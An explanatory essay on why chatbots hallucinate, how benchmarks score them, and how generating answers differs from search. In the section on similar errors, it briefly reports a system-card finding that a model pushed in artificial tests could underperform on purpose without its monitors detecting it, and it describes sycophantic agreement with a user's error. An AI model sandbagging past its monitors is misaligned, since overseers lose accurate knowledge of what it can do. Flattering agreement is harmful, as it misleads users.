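# The limits of current chatbots: hallucination, brittle reasoning and the difference from search engines

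## What a chatbot is made of

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct. Yet a chatbot may still invent a birthplace and a career for a person few people have written about.

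Researchers have measured how much less accurate language models are on obscure subjects. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tested models on writing biographies of people grouped by how often they appear in text. Llama 3.1 70B, an older model from Meta, got a substantially smaller share of its claims right when the person was rarely mentioned. The accuracy of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, also drops on obscure subjects, but by less. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a test on rivers, disasters and cars, GPT-5's factual scores were 0.74 to 0.88 on well-known items and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones.

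Following one question through a chatbot's parts shows where such errors come from. Suppose a user types, "In what year did the engineer Tobias Rennick die?" Rennick is imaginary, but suppose he built a few small bridges in Victorian England and that a single parish history on the web gives the year of his death, 1889.

### Tokens, prediction and sampling

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Engineers call these pieces tokens. A token can be a whole common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or a few digits, so "engineer" is probably one token and "Rennick" two or three. Companies bill by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens that the customer sends and $40 per million that the model generates.

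The model takes the whole sequence of tokens so far, puts it through a very long series of arithmetic operations, and gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. The numbers that steer this arithmetic, many billions of them, are the model's weights. A formula called softmax then turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The software then samples a token, meaning that it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the sequence and repeats the process, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

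The T in the formula is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20% at a temperature of 1, they have roughly two thirds, a quarter and a tenth at 0.5. Close to zero, the model picks the most likely token every time. A low temperature makes answers repeatable, but it doesn't make them true. If the most likely token is wrong, the user gets the same wrong answer at each attempt.

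After the model has produced "Tobias Rennick died in", the next token is the year, if we treat a year as one token for simplicity. If the question were about Charles Darwin, almost all of the probability would be on 1882. For Rennick, the probability may be spread over the several decades in which Victorian engineers tended to die, with 1889 slightly more or less likely than the years around it. Sampling picks one of these years anyway. The finished sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Darwin, and the user doesn't see how flat the distribution was.

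### Pretraining

The weights begin as random numbers. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and an optimisation procedure nudges the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

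Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the model's training data as public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The company filtered the data and removed duplicates. The model's knowledge ends in June 2026.

The penalty, −log p, falls when the model assigns a higher probability to a sentence on a web page, whether the sentence is true or false. Models still pick up a vast number of facts this way, because a text about Darwin is much easier to predict if the weights encode when he died. But while thousands of pages push the weights towards 1882 for Darwin, only one pushes them towards 1889 for Rennick. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in the pretraining data.

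### Post-training

A model fresh from pretraining only continues text. It might follow the question about Rennick with an answer, or with four more quiz questions about engineers. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by first having it imitate example conversations and then giving it feedback on its own answers.

Some of the feedback comes from people. Anthropic uses workers from outside platforms to choose the best of several answers, a task it calls preference selection. In the standard method, developers fit a second model to such choices. This model gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). The developers then adjust the chatbot's weights to favour answers with high scores. A worker who compares two replies about Rennick is unlikely to look up the parish history, so the score can reflect how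 good an answer looks to someone who has not checked it.

Other feedback is automatic. In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made one such method, GRPO, famous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes it as comparing groups of outputs against predefined rules. For example, the model might write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, two of them correct. Each correct solution earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, for an average of 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.73 for the correct solutions and −0.58 for the wrong ones. It then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more probable. This works well wherever a program can do the marking, as with numerical results or computer code that has to pass tests. A program could also mark the question about Rennick, but only if somebody had already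 supplied 1889 as the correct answer.

Developers can also use post-training to teach a model to decline to answer, and models differ considerably in how readily they do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, by less than the margin of error.

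### Written reasoning and tools

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps are ordinary tokens that become part of the sequence, so every later prediction depends on them. This lets the model work through a long calculation in small pieces and go back over a piece that does not fit. Developers usually train models to do this through reinforcement learning with automatic marking.

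The benefit is doubtful in Rennick's case. The model might write that he finished a bridge in 1871, that engineers of the period often lived into their sixties, and that he therefore died around 1890. That is a reasonable estimate, but it becomes a fabrication when the final answer leaves out the reasoning and states 1890 as a fact.

A tool gives the model information from outside its weights. The model generates a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues predicting from there. If a web search finds the parish history, the words "died in 1889" are added to the sequence, and 1889 becomes much more probable. The model still generates the final sentence token by token, and it can misread the page or use details about a different Rennick.

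With search switched off, no step in this process compares the year with a document. The Riemann proof, by contrast, can be checked because it exists as code for Lean, a program that, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), checks whether each step follows logically from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. The model can produce any number of bad attempts, and Lean will reject them. No equivalent program exists for checking when a minor engineer such as Rennick died.

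### The model and the product

The model is only the weights. People use a product that combines the weights with standing instructions from the company (the system prompt), safety filters, tools and a setting for how much reasoning to do. As of late November 2026, the leading models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family, and each is available in several such products.

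Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names. Claude Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted organisations. The software around the weights can greatly change a test result. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports how an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, did on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The testing firm Vals AI first let a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whenever Fable refused a question, and Fable scored 93% and took second place. When refusals counted as failures, Fable scored 56% and came 94th. The higher score mixes the answers of two models and the lower one largely measures a safety filter, so neither isolates what the weights can do.

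Tools also affect scores. In *System Card* (2026), posted on the forum Hacker News, the user be7a collected results for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-vetted questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 40.0% correctly without tools and 53.1% with them.

Customers can also choose how much reasoning a model does. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* opens with advice on picking an effort level, partly because easy requests can take too long. More effort does not always improve results much. On a test of factual recall, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right at its highest setting and 67% at the next one down. Both settings are near the top of the range, so the comparison cannot show how the model would do with very little reasoning. But the result is consistent with the Rennick example, in which more reasoning cannot supply the missing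 year.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The questions in one benchmark, AA-Omniscience, cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, published a tenth of the questions (600) when it launched the benchmark and kept the rest private. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero.

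The scoring rule matters as much as the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of the models the firm lists, but it got about 22 in every hundred questions wrong, so its net score is only 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54.

The private questions guard against contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. Artificial Analysis found that, across 86 models, net scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of those on the private ones, which is some evidence against contamination. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT‑6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When the best models all score that high, a test can no longer distinguish between them and is called saturated. When Artificial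 Analysis removed saturated questions from its own benchmark, most models' scores fell, though the models had not changed.

Two reputable benchmarks can also rank different models first. On 17 November 2026 Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2 on an index that combines nine evaluations. Nine days later Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, but called Astra bad at software engineering.

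Models can score high on one task and low on another that looks easier to a human. Stanford HAI contrasts the gold-medal performance of Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with results on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. The best model on ClockBench read 50.1% of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people.

### Once, usually and reliably

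People often confuse the claims that a system can do something, that it usually does it, and that others can rely on it to do it. A single success establishes the first claim. The Riemann proof is one such success. Torres, in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), cites a report in *Quanta Magazine* that the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. The failed attempts do not weaken the result, because Lean verified the final version.

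Most benchmarks measure a success rate over many tasks, which is the evidence needed to show that a system usually succeeds. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, where AI agents carry out tasks on a real computer, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. The best agents usually succeeded but still failed about one time in three.

Whether people can rely on a chatbot depends on more than its average score. It also depends on how consistently the chatbot succeeds at the same kind of task, how serious a failure would be, and whether anyone would notice it. If a model gets 68 of a biographer's hundred questions right and 22 wrong, the average doesn't reveal that the wrong dates look just like the right ones. Work tasks raise the same difficulty. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real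 tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

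## Generating an answer and looking one up

A search engine can also give someone the wrong year for an engineer's death, but it does so through a different process, and its mistakes are usually easier to trace.

### How a search engine works

Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. A crawler is a program that finds web pages, mostly by following links, and downloads them. The indexing software analyses each page, chooses a main version if the same text appears at several addresses, and stores the result in a database. At its core, a traditional index is like the index of a book, listing the pages that contain each word.

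Serving begins when somebody types a query. The engine looks up the words, and often related words, and collects the pages that match. It then ranks them by estimated relevance, which can depend on the user's location and device. Google says its systems sort through hundreds of billions of pages and other items in a fraction of a second. The user gets a list of links to material that somebody has published.

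A language model working without web search relies only on parametric memory, meaning whatever it can retrieve from its trained weights, because it has no pages to look up.

### One question, two routes

Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, well known to other researchers but not to the general public. Suppose someone wants to know the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

A search engine starts from the words in the query. "Kalai" is a rare name, so only a tiny fraction of the engine's hundreds of billions of pages contain it. Some of these pages, perhaps a library catalogue or an academic CV, also contain "dissertation" or "PhD thesis". The engine ranks them, and the user opens one and reads the title.

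A search can fail in several ways. The crawler may never have visited the right page, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl, index or show any particular page. The engine may rank the right page below pages about another academic named Kalai. The top result may contain a mistake, but even then the page exists, and the user can see who published it and compare it with others.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed it at Harvard in 2005. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" and placed it at MIT in 2007. None of the titles is correct,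 and Kalai finished the dissertation in 2001.

Next-token prediction can produce such a title. If the training text connects Kalai with machine learning, words from that field become probable, and the model generates a plausible dissertation title in the right subject. A search engine would not have made up a title, though it might have returned somebody else's dissertation.

### Sources, repetition and missing answers

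A search result comes with an address, so a reader can tell a university library from an anonymous blog. When a chatbot answers from parametric memory, the reader has no address to check. If the user asks for a source, the model generates the reference the same way it generated the answer, and may cite an article that does not exist.

A chatbot can invent a source or omit a real one even when its answer is correct. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan once asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes. At one point it falsely told them that one of them had already asked the question on an online forum and received an answer. After more failed attempts, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They later discovered that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier, but GPT-5 had not cited him.

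A chatbot can also give different answers when the same question is repeated. Search results vary with place, device and date, but two people who open the same page on the same day will usually read the same text. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Inconsistent answers suggest that the model is guessing. Consistent answers are only weak evidence that it is right, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

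A search engine can also add new material to its index as soon as its crawler finds it, while a chatbot's weights stay fixed once training ends. A model whose training data ends in June cannot recall something that happened in November, and its developers can't add the news by editing one entry.

The difference is largest when there is nothing to find. A search engine can return an empty page or results that are obviously irrelevant. A language model always has a next token to generate, and it will produce "I don't know" only if training has made those words more probable than a guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of training and scoring models reward guessing.

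Most chatbots can now search the web and read what they find, which combines the two routes and brings in errors of its own.

### Why the weights are not a database

A database might store Kalai's dissertation as a row with a name, a title and a year. Someone could look up the row by any of the three, or delete it without changing any other row. A model doesn't store facts separately like this. Pretraining runs trillions of tokens through the same set of weights, and adjusting them to make one sentence more probable changes weights that the model also uses for many others. Facts therefore overlap in the weights, and whether the model recalls one can depend on how the question is worded.

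In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task were right. Their stricter test of knowledge required the model to pass four questions without the passage, two asking about the fact in the order Wikipedia presented it and two in reverse.

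GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without written reasoning. With reasoning, models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. The leading models had encoded popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points.

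This complicates the explanation for errors on obscure subjects. A model may have stored a fact that appears on few pages and still fail to recall it when asked directly. It is unclear how far this applies beyond Wikipedia, because developers are likely to favour Wikipedia as training material, and a model may retain nothing usable from a single parish history about Tobias Rennick. The storage test is also indirect, since a model could sometimes guess the missing words from the passage, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

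### The reversal curse

The best-known example of recall that depends on the question comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-3 extra training on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". On facts of this form, the model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. The researchers also trained it on sentences that put the name first. When given only the description from one of these, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

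They found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent and asked for the famous child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though the researchers counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, which would lower the second figure. But the Llama models they tested had no such training, and they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

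The training penalty suggests why this happens. Training on a sentence that begins "Tom Cruise's mother is" makes the model more likely to produce "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after those words. It does not directly make the model more likely to produce "Tom Cruise" when asked who Pfeiffer's son is. Models can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the failure lies in what they retain from training, not in their grasp of the logic.

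Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare however large the collection of text. A rare fact may appear in only one order. The researchers trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once backwards, with names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

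Later models do much better, though a gap remains. In the Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the questions in the original order and 74% of the reversed ones. These questions differ from the ones about celebrities, so the figures don't measure progress since GPT-4. When the questions were multiple-choice, the models did no worse on the reversed ones, probably because they could check each option in the familiar order.

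Written reasoning can work in the same way. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models trained to reason about newly learned facts proposed several names and then checked each against what they could recall about it. This helped, but strict reversals from memory remained difficult. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models whose training had largely removed the reversal curse, and found that their internal representations of a fact and its reverse were still far apart. The models seemed to have stored the two directions separately, whereas a database would need only one row for both.

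### The blurry JPEG

In February 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave a popular description of this kind of memory when he called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG is a file format that shrinks photographs by discarding fine detail, so the software displaying them has to approximate what is missing. Willison (2023) summarises the comparison by saying that ChatGPT compresses a vast amount of information, loses much of it, and fills the gaps with grammatical text.

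The comparison fits the invented dissertation titles well. The models had retained the general subject but lost the details, and they generated plausible ones in their place. The comparison also explains why an error may not look like one, since the invented text is as fluent as the rest.

Language models and compression are also linked mathematically. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, which is one bit if p is 0.5 and about 6.6 bits if p is 0.01. The total over a text is the pretraining penalty in different units, which is why *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) treats language modelling and learning to compress text as equivalent.

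That kind of compression is lossless, however. Someone with the model and the compressed file can restore the original text exactly, because the file has the information needed to pick the right token at every step, even where the model predicted poorly. A chatbot answering from memory has the weights but no such file. The weights may be enough to give the year of Darwin's death, but the chatbot lacks the bits that specify 1889 as the year of Rennick's.

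Chiang's comparison is less accurate about how the loss is distributed. A JPEG normally applies one quality setting to the whole image, whereas a model may store one book almost word for word and hardly anything of another. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered two entire books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, nearly verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers could extract much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of *Orlando*, which even the largest Llama 2 model had barely memorised. Larger models generally reproduced more.

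Unlike a language model's answer, a blurred photograph shows the viewer where detail is missing. Opening a JPEG can only give back an approximation of the original picture, whereas a language model can combine what it has retained to answer a question that appears nowhere in its training text.

### "Only a fuzzy search engine"

Some people go further than Chiang and call a chatbot only a fuzzy search engine. Scholars have defended a related but more careful idea. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues group the models with writing, print and internet search, as ways for people to use what others have learned. Their claim is mainly about what the models do for society, and it could be right even if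 a model's internal workings are quite unlike a search engine's.

The blunter claim depends on what happens inside the model. Its starting premise is that everything a chatbot produces derives from text people wrote. That is largely true of pretraining, though developers also use text from other models and, in post-training, rewards from programs that check answers.

When a model recites *1984*, it does something close to finding a stored passage that roughly matches the question. It can't have found the three made-up titles for Kalai's dissertation this way, because nobody had written them. The errors that critics cite most often are therefore evidence that the model is doing something other than search.

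Even if all of a chatbot's material comes from people, it doesn't follow that it can never give a correct answer that nobody has already written down. A person can prove a new theorem with methods learned from books. We need evidence to tell whether models do the same, and one episode from 2025 seemed at first to show that they don't.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems scattered through papers and letters. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website in 2023 to collect them. The site labels many of them "open", which in practice roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

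In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) concluded that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own".

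Olson was right that the solutions were old, but GPT-5 had supplied references for them and had not claimed them as its own. People at OpenAI described the results as new. The model had also been using web search, so the episode provides little evidence about parametric memory.

The searches took more than matching words. The solution to problem 1043 was in a side comment in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a theorem about a slightly different question and added the short step that turned it into a partial answer. The episode is good evidence that a chatbot can be an excellent search tool. Finding an existing answer doesn't show whether the model could have worked one out, so the episode is no evidence that chatbots can only search.

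It can be hard to tell whether a system generated an answer or looked it up. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind system on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of its answers. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the correct ones addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of these 13 problems already had published solutions. The system pointed to the published solution for five of them and produced its own for the other four, but the team could not rule out that it had absorbed the published ones in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". The remaining four of the 13 results seemed new, but the team considered none of them worth a research paper by itself.

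Two amateurs ran into the same difficulty at Christmas. Kevin Barreto, a student, and a friend, Liam Price, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. In early January Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro on problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that the community recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no known precedent. Barreto, who was also on the DeepMind paper, stressed that the argument closely followed earlier human work.

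In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled an important question, the unit distance problem of 1946. It asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured a limit, and mathematicians generally believed it. The model found a counterexample, so there was no published answer to copy. It used known tools, but their application to this problem appears to be new, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, which adds that human mathematicians still had to clean up the proof.

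Literature search is still a large part of what AI contributes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a community register of AI work on Erdős problems had at least 77 entries for literature searches and at least 116 for collaborations between people and AI.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test in *FrontierMath Erdős* so that models could not find a ready-made solution. Bloom chose 68 important problems that nobody was known to have solved as of August 2026. The models had no internet access, only an offline collection of papers from 2022 or earlier, and they had to write their proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first results, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five.

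Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem may still be a rearrangement of existing ideas, and that experts can need time to tell whether it contains a new one. The originality of the five proofs is therefore open to dispute, but no search engine could have returned them, because they were not on any page.

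## What counts as a hallucination and how often it happens

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by its supposed source. The three titles that chatbots made up for Adam Kalai's dissertation are typical examples. A string of nonsense words doesn't qualify because it isn't plausible. A line of dialogue in a short story and an estimate such as "perhaps around 1890" don't qualify because they aren't presented as fact.

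This definition applies to a statement regardless of how the chatbot came to make it. Chatbots produce false statements in several ways, some of which have their own names.

### Similar errors with other causes

If a chatbot multiplies 17 by 24 and gives 418, it has made an ordinary calculation error. The question contained everything needed to reach the correct answer, 408. Many people wouldn't call this a hallucination, though some now use the word for any wrong answer.

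Models can learn misconceptions from their training text. For example, many people have written that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a model can learn the claim from them. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing. They cite TruthfulQA, a test on which models reproduce familiar misconceptions.

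An outdated fact was true when somebody wrote it down. For example, a model trained before November 2026 and without web search will probably say that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

A chatbot may also go along with a user's mistake, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a user writes, "Tobias Rennick died in 1891, didn't he?" and the chatbot agrees with this wrong year, although it gives 1889 when asked neutrally. Asking again in neutral words, in a new conversation, is a simple way to check whether an error came from the user.

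Deliberate deception means giving a false answer in order to mislead when the right one is available. Showing that a wrong answer was deceptive takes other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or its success on the same task under other conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in artificial tests where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. If a model invents a year for Rennick because it never stored the real one, deception isn't needed to explain the error.

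How to fix an error depends on its cause. Newer training data will correct an outdated fact, but it won't stop a model from making up dissertation titles. Comparing answers with an answer key doesn't show why an answer is wrong, so published "hallucination rates" usually include errors from all these causes. Terven and colleagues also warn that software looking for an exact match may reject a valid answer that is worded differently from the key.

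### Factuality and faithfulness

Researchers often divide hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material or instructions the user supplied.

An answer can be factually accurate but unfaithful to its source, or the reverse. Suppose a company founded in 1958 misprints the year as 1985 in its report. A summary that repeats 1985 is faithful to the report but false. If the summary gives 1958 without noting the correction, it is true but unfaithful, and it would mislead an editor who wanted to know what the report contained.

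People who study automatic summaries further divide faithfulness errors into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a report gives profits of £4 million and the summary gives £6 million. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a claim that profits were the highest in a decade. The claim may be true, but the reader would have to look beyond the report to find out.

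Some researchers now use "extrinsic" for statements that conflict with the model's training data. This definition is hard to apply to commercial models because companies rarely publish the data. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by judging answers against authoritative publications.

### Three hard cases

A lucky guess is not a hallucination under the definition above, since the statement is true and cites no source. But the same process may produce both lucky guesses and wrong answers. For *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked dozens of models for a biography of Martin Monperrus, a software researcher who is not widely known. Monperrus finished his doctorate in 2008, and several models gave 2007 or 2009. Guesses within such a narrow range will often be right, and a test will count them as knowledge.

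Suppose a chatbot correctly gives 1882 as the year of Darwin's death but cites a biography that does not exist. The answer still contains a hallucination, because citing the biography falsely implies that it exists and supports the date. A test that checks only the date will miss the false citation, but a lawyer who files one in court can get into serious trouble.

The third case is a summary with an invented figure. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper Illingworth had co-written. Claude wrote that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It did not look at memory or contain the 27% figure. Claude also gave the year as 2019 instead of 2018.

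The 27% figure is a hallucination because the summary wrongly attributes it to this paper, and it would still be one if another team had measured exactly that effect. It is also a faithfulness error if Claude had the paper's text to work from, which Illingworth does not mention. If Claude relied on parametric memory, it made a factual error about a publication.

Illingworth now more often sees summaries that overstate a real finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. A 2025 comparison that Illingworth cites covered 4,900 summaries by ten models. In one part of it, summaries from three of the models were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as experts' summaries of the same medical articles. If a source supports only "the drug helped these patients", then "the drug helps patients" fits the definition of hallucination. Whether to call it that is debatable,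 because the change in wording is small and journalists and press officers make it too.

### Confabulation and bullshit

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there, but a chatbot answering from memory isn't perceiving anything. One alternative is "confabulation", a psychology term for false memories that people, often those with brain damage, recount without meaning to deceive.

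In a narrower technical sense, "confabulation" refers to arbitrary errors, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Terven and colleagues describe a method for detecting confabulations in this sense, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. The method can miss an error that the model repeats every time.

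In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed "bullshit" as an alternative to "hallucination". In Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word, a bullshitter is indifferent to the truth, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it. They argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense because the system is designed to produce convincing text. Pretraining gives their view some support, since the penalty for a poor prediction doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

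Post-training weakens the argument. Developers now reward correct answers and teach models to decline, and a model that declines mainly when it would have been wrong is at least partly sensitive to truth. A defender of the term can reply that only the developers care about truth, and that training can make an indifferent speaker more accurate without making it care. "Hallucination" has remained the usual word, perhaps because it is familiar.

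### Four ways to count wrong answers

Suppose a chatbot gets 60 out of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines to answer 10. People could reasonably calculate several different hallucination rates from these results.

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions, where the model declines to answer. The three main measures are:

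Error rate = i / (c + p + i + a)

AA-Omniscience hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The error rate in the example is 30 out of 100, or 30%. The hallucination rate leaves out the 60 correct answers, so it is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The net score is 60 minus 30, or +30.

The 75% is a share of the questions the chatbot failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. In three out of four of those failures, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partly correct one.

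Someone who has just received an answer may care more about a fourth number, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which Terven and colleagues call selective risk. In the example it is 30 out of 90, or 33%.

Two organisations can use the name "hallucination rate" for different formulas. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a test of about four thousand factual questions with short answers. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document that reports a model's test results, OpenAI gave the August 2025 version an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49%. These add up to 95%, so OpenAI seems to have divided the wrong answers by all the questions, with the model declining the remaining 5%. The AA-Omniscience formula divides the wrong answers by all the questions not answered correctly, which would give a hallucination rate of 91% (49 out of 54) for the same answers.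 A version from October got 44% right and 52% wrong, which lowers the net score (right minus wrong) from −3 to −8.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues describe how Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. An automated system wrote them from authoritative publications, then revised or removed the unclear ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Each question calls for a short, exact answer that probably only an expert would know.

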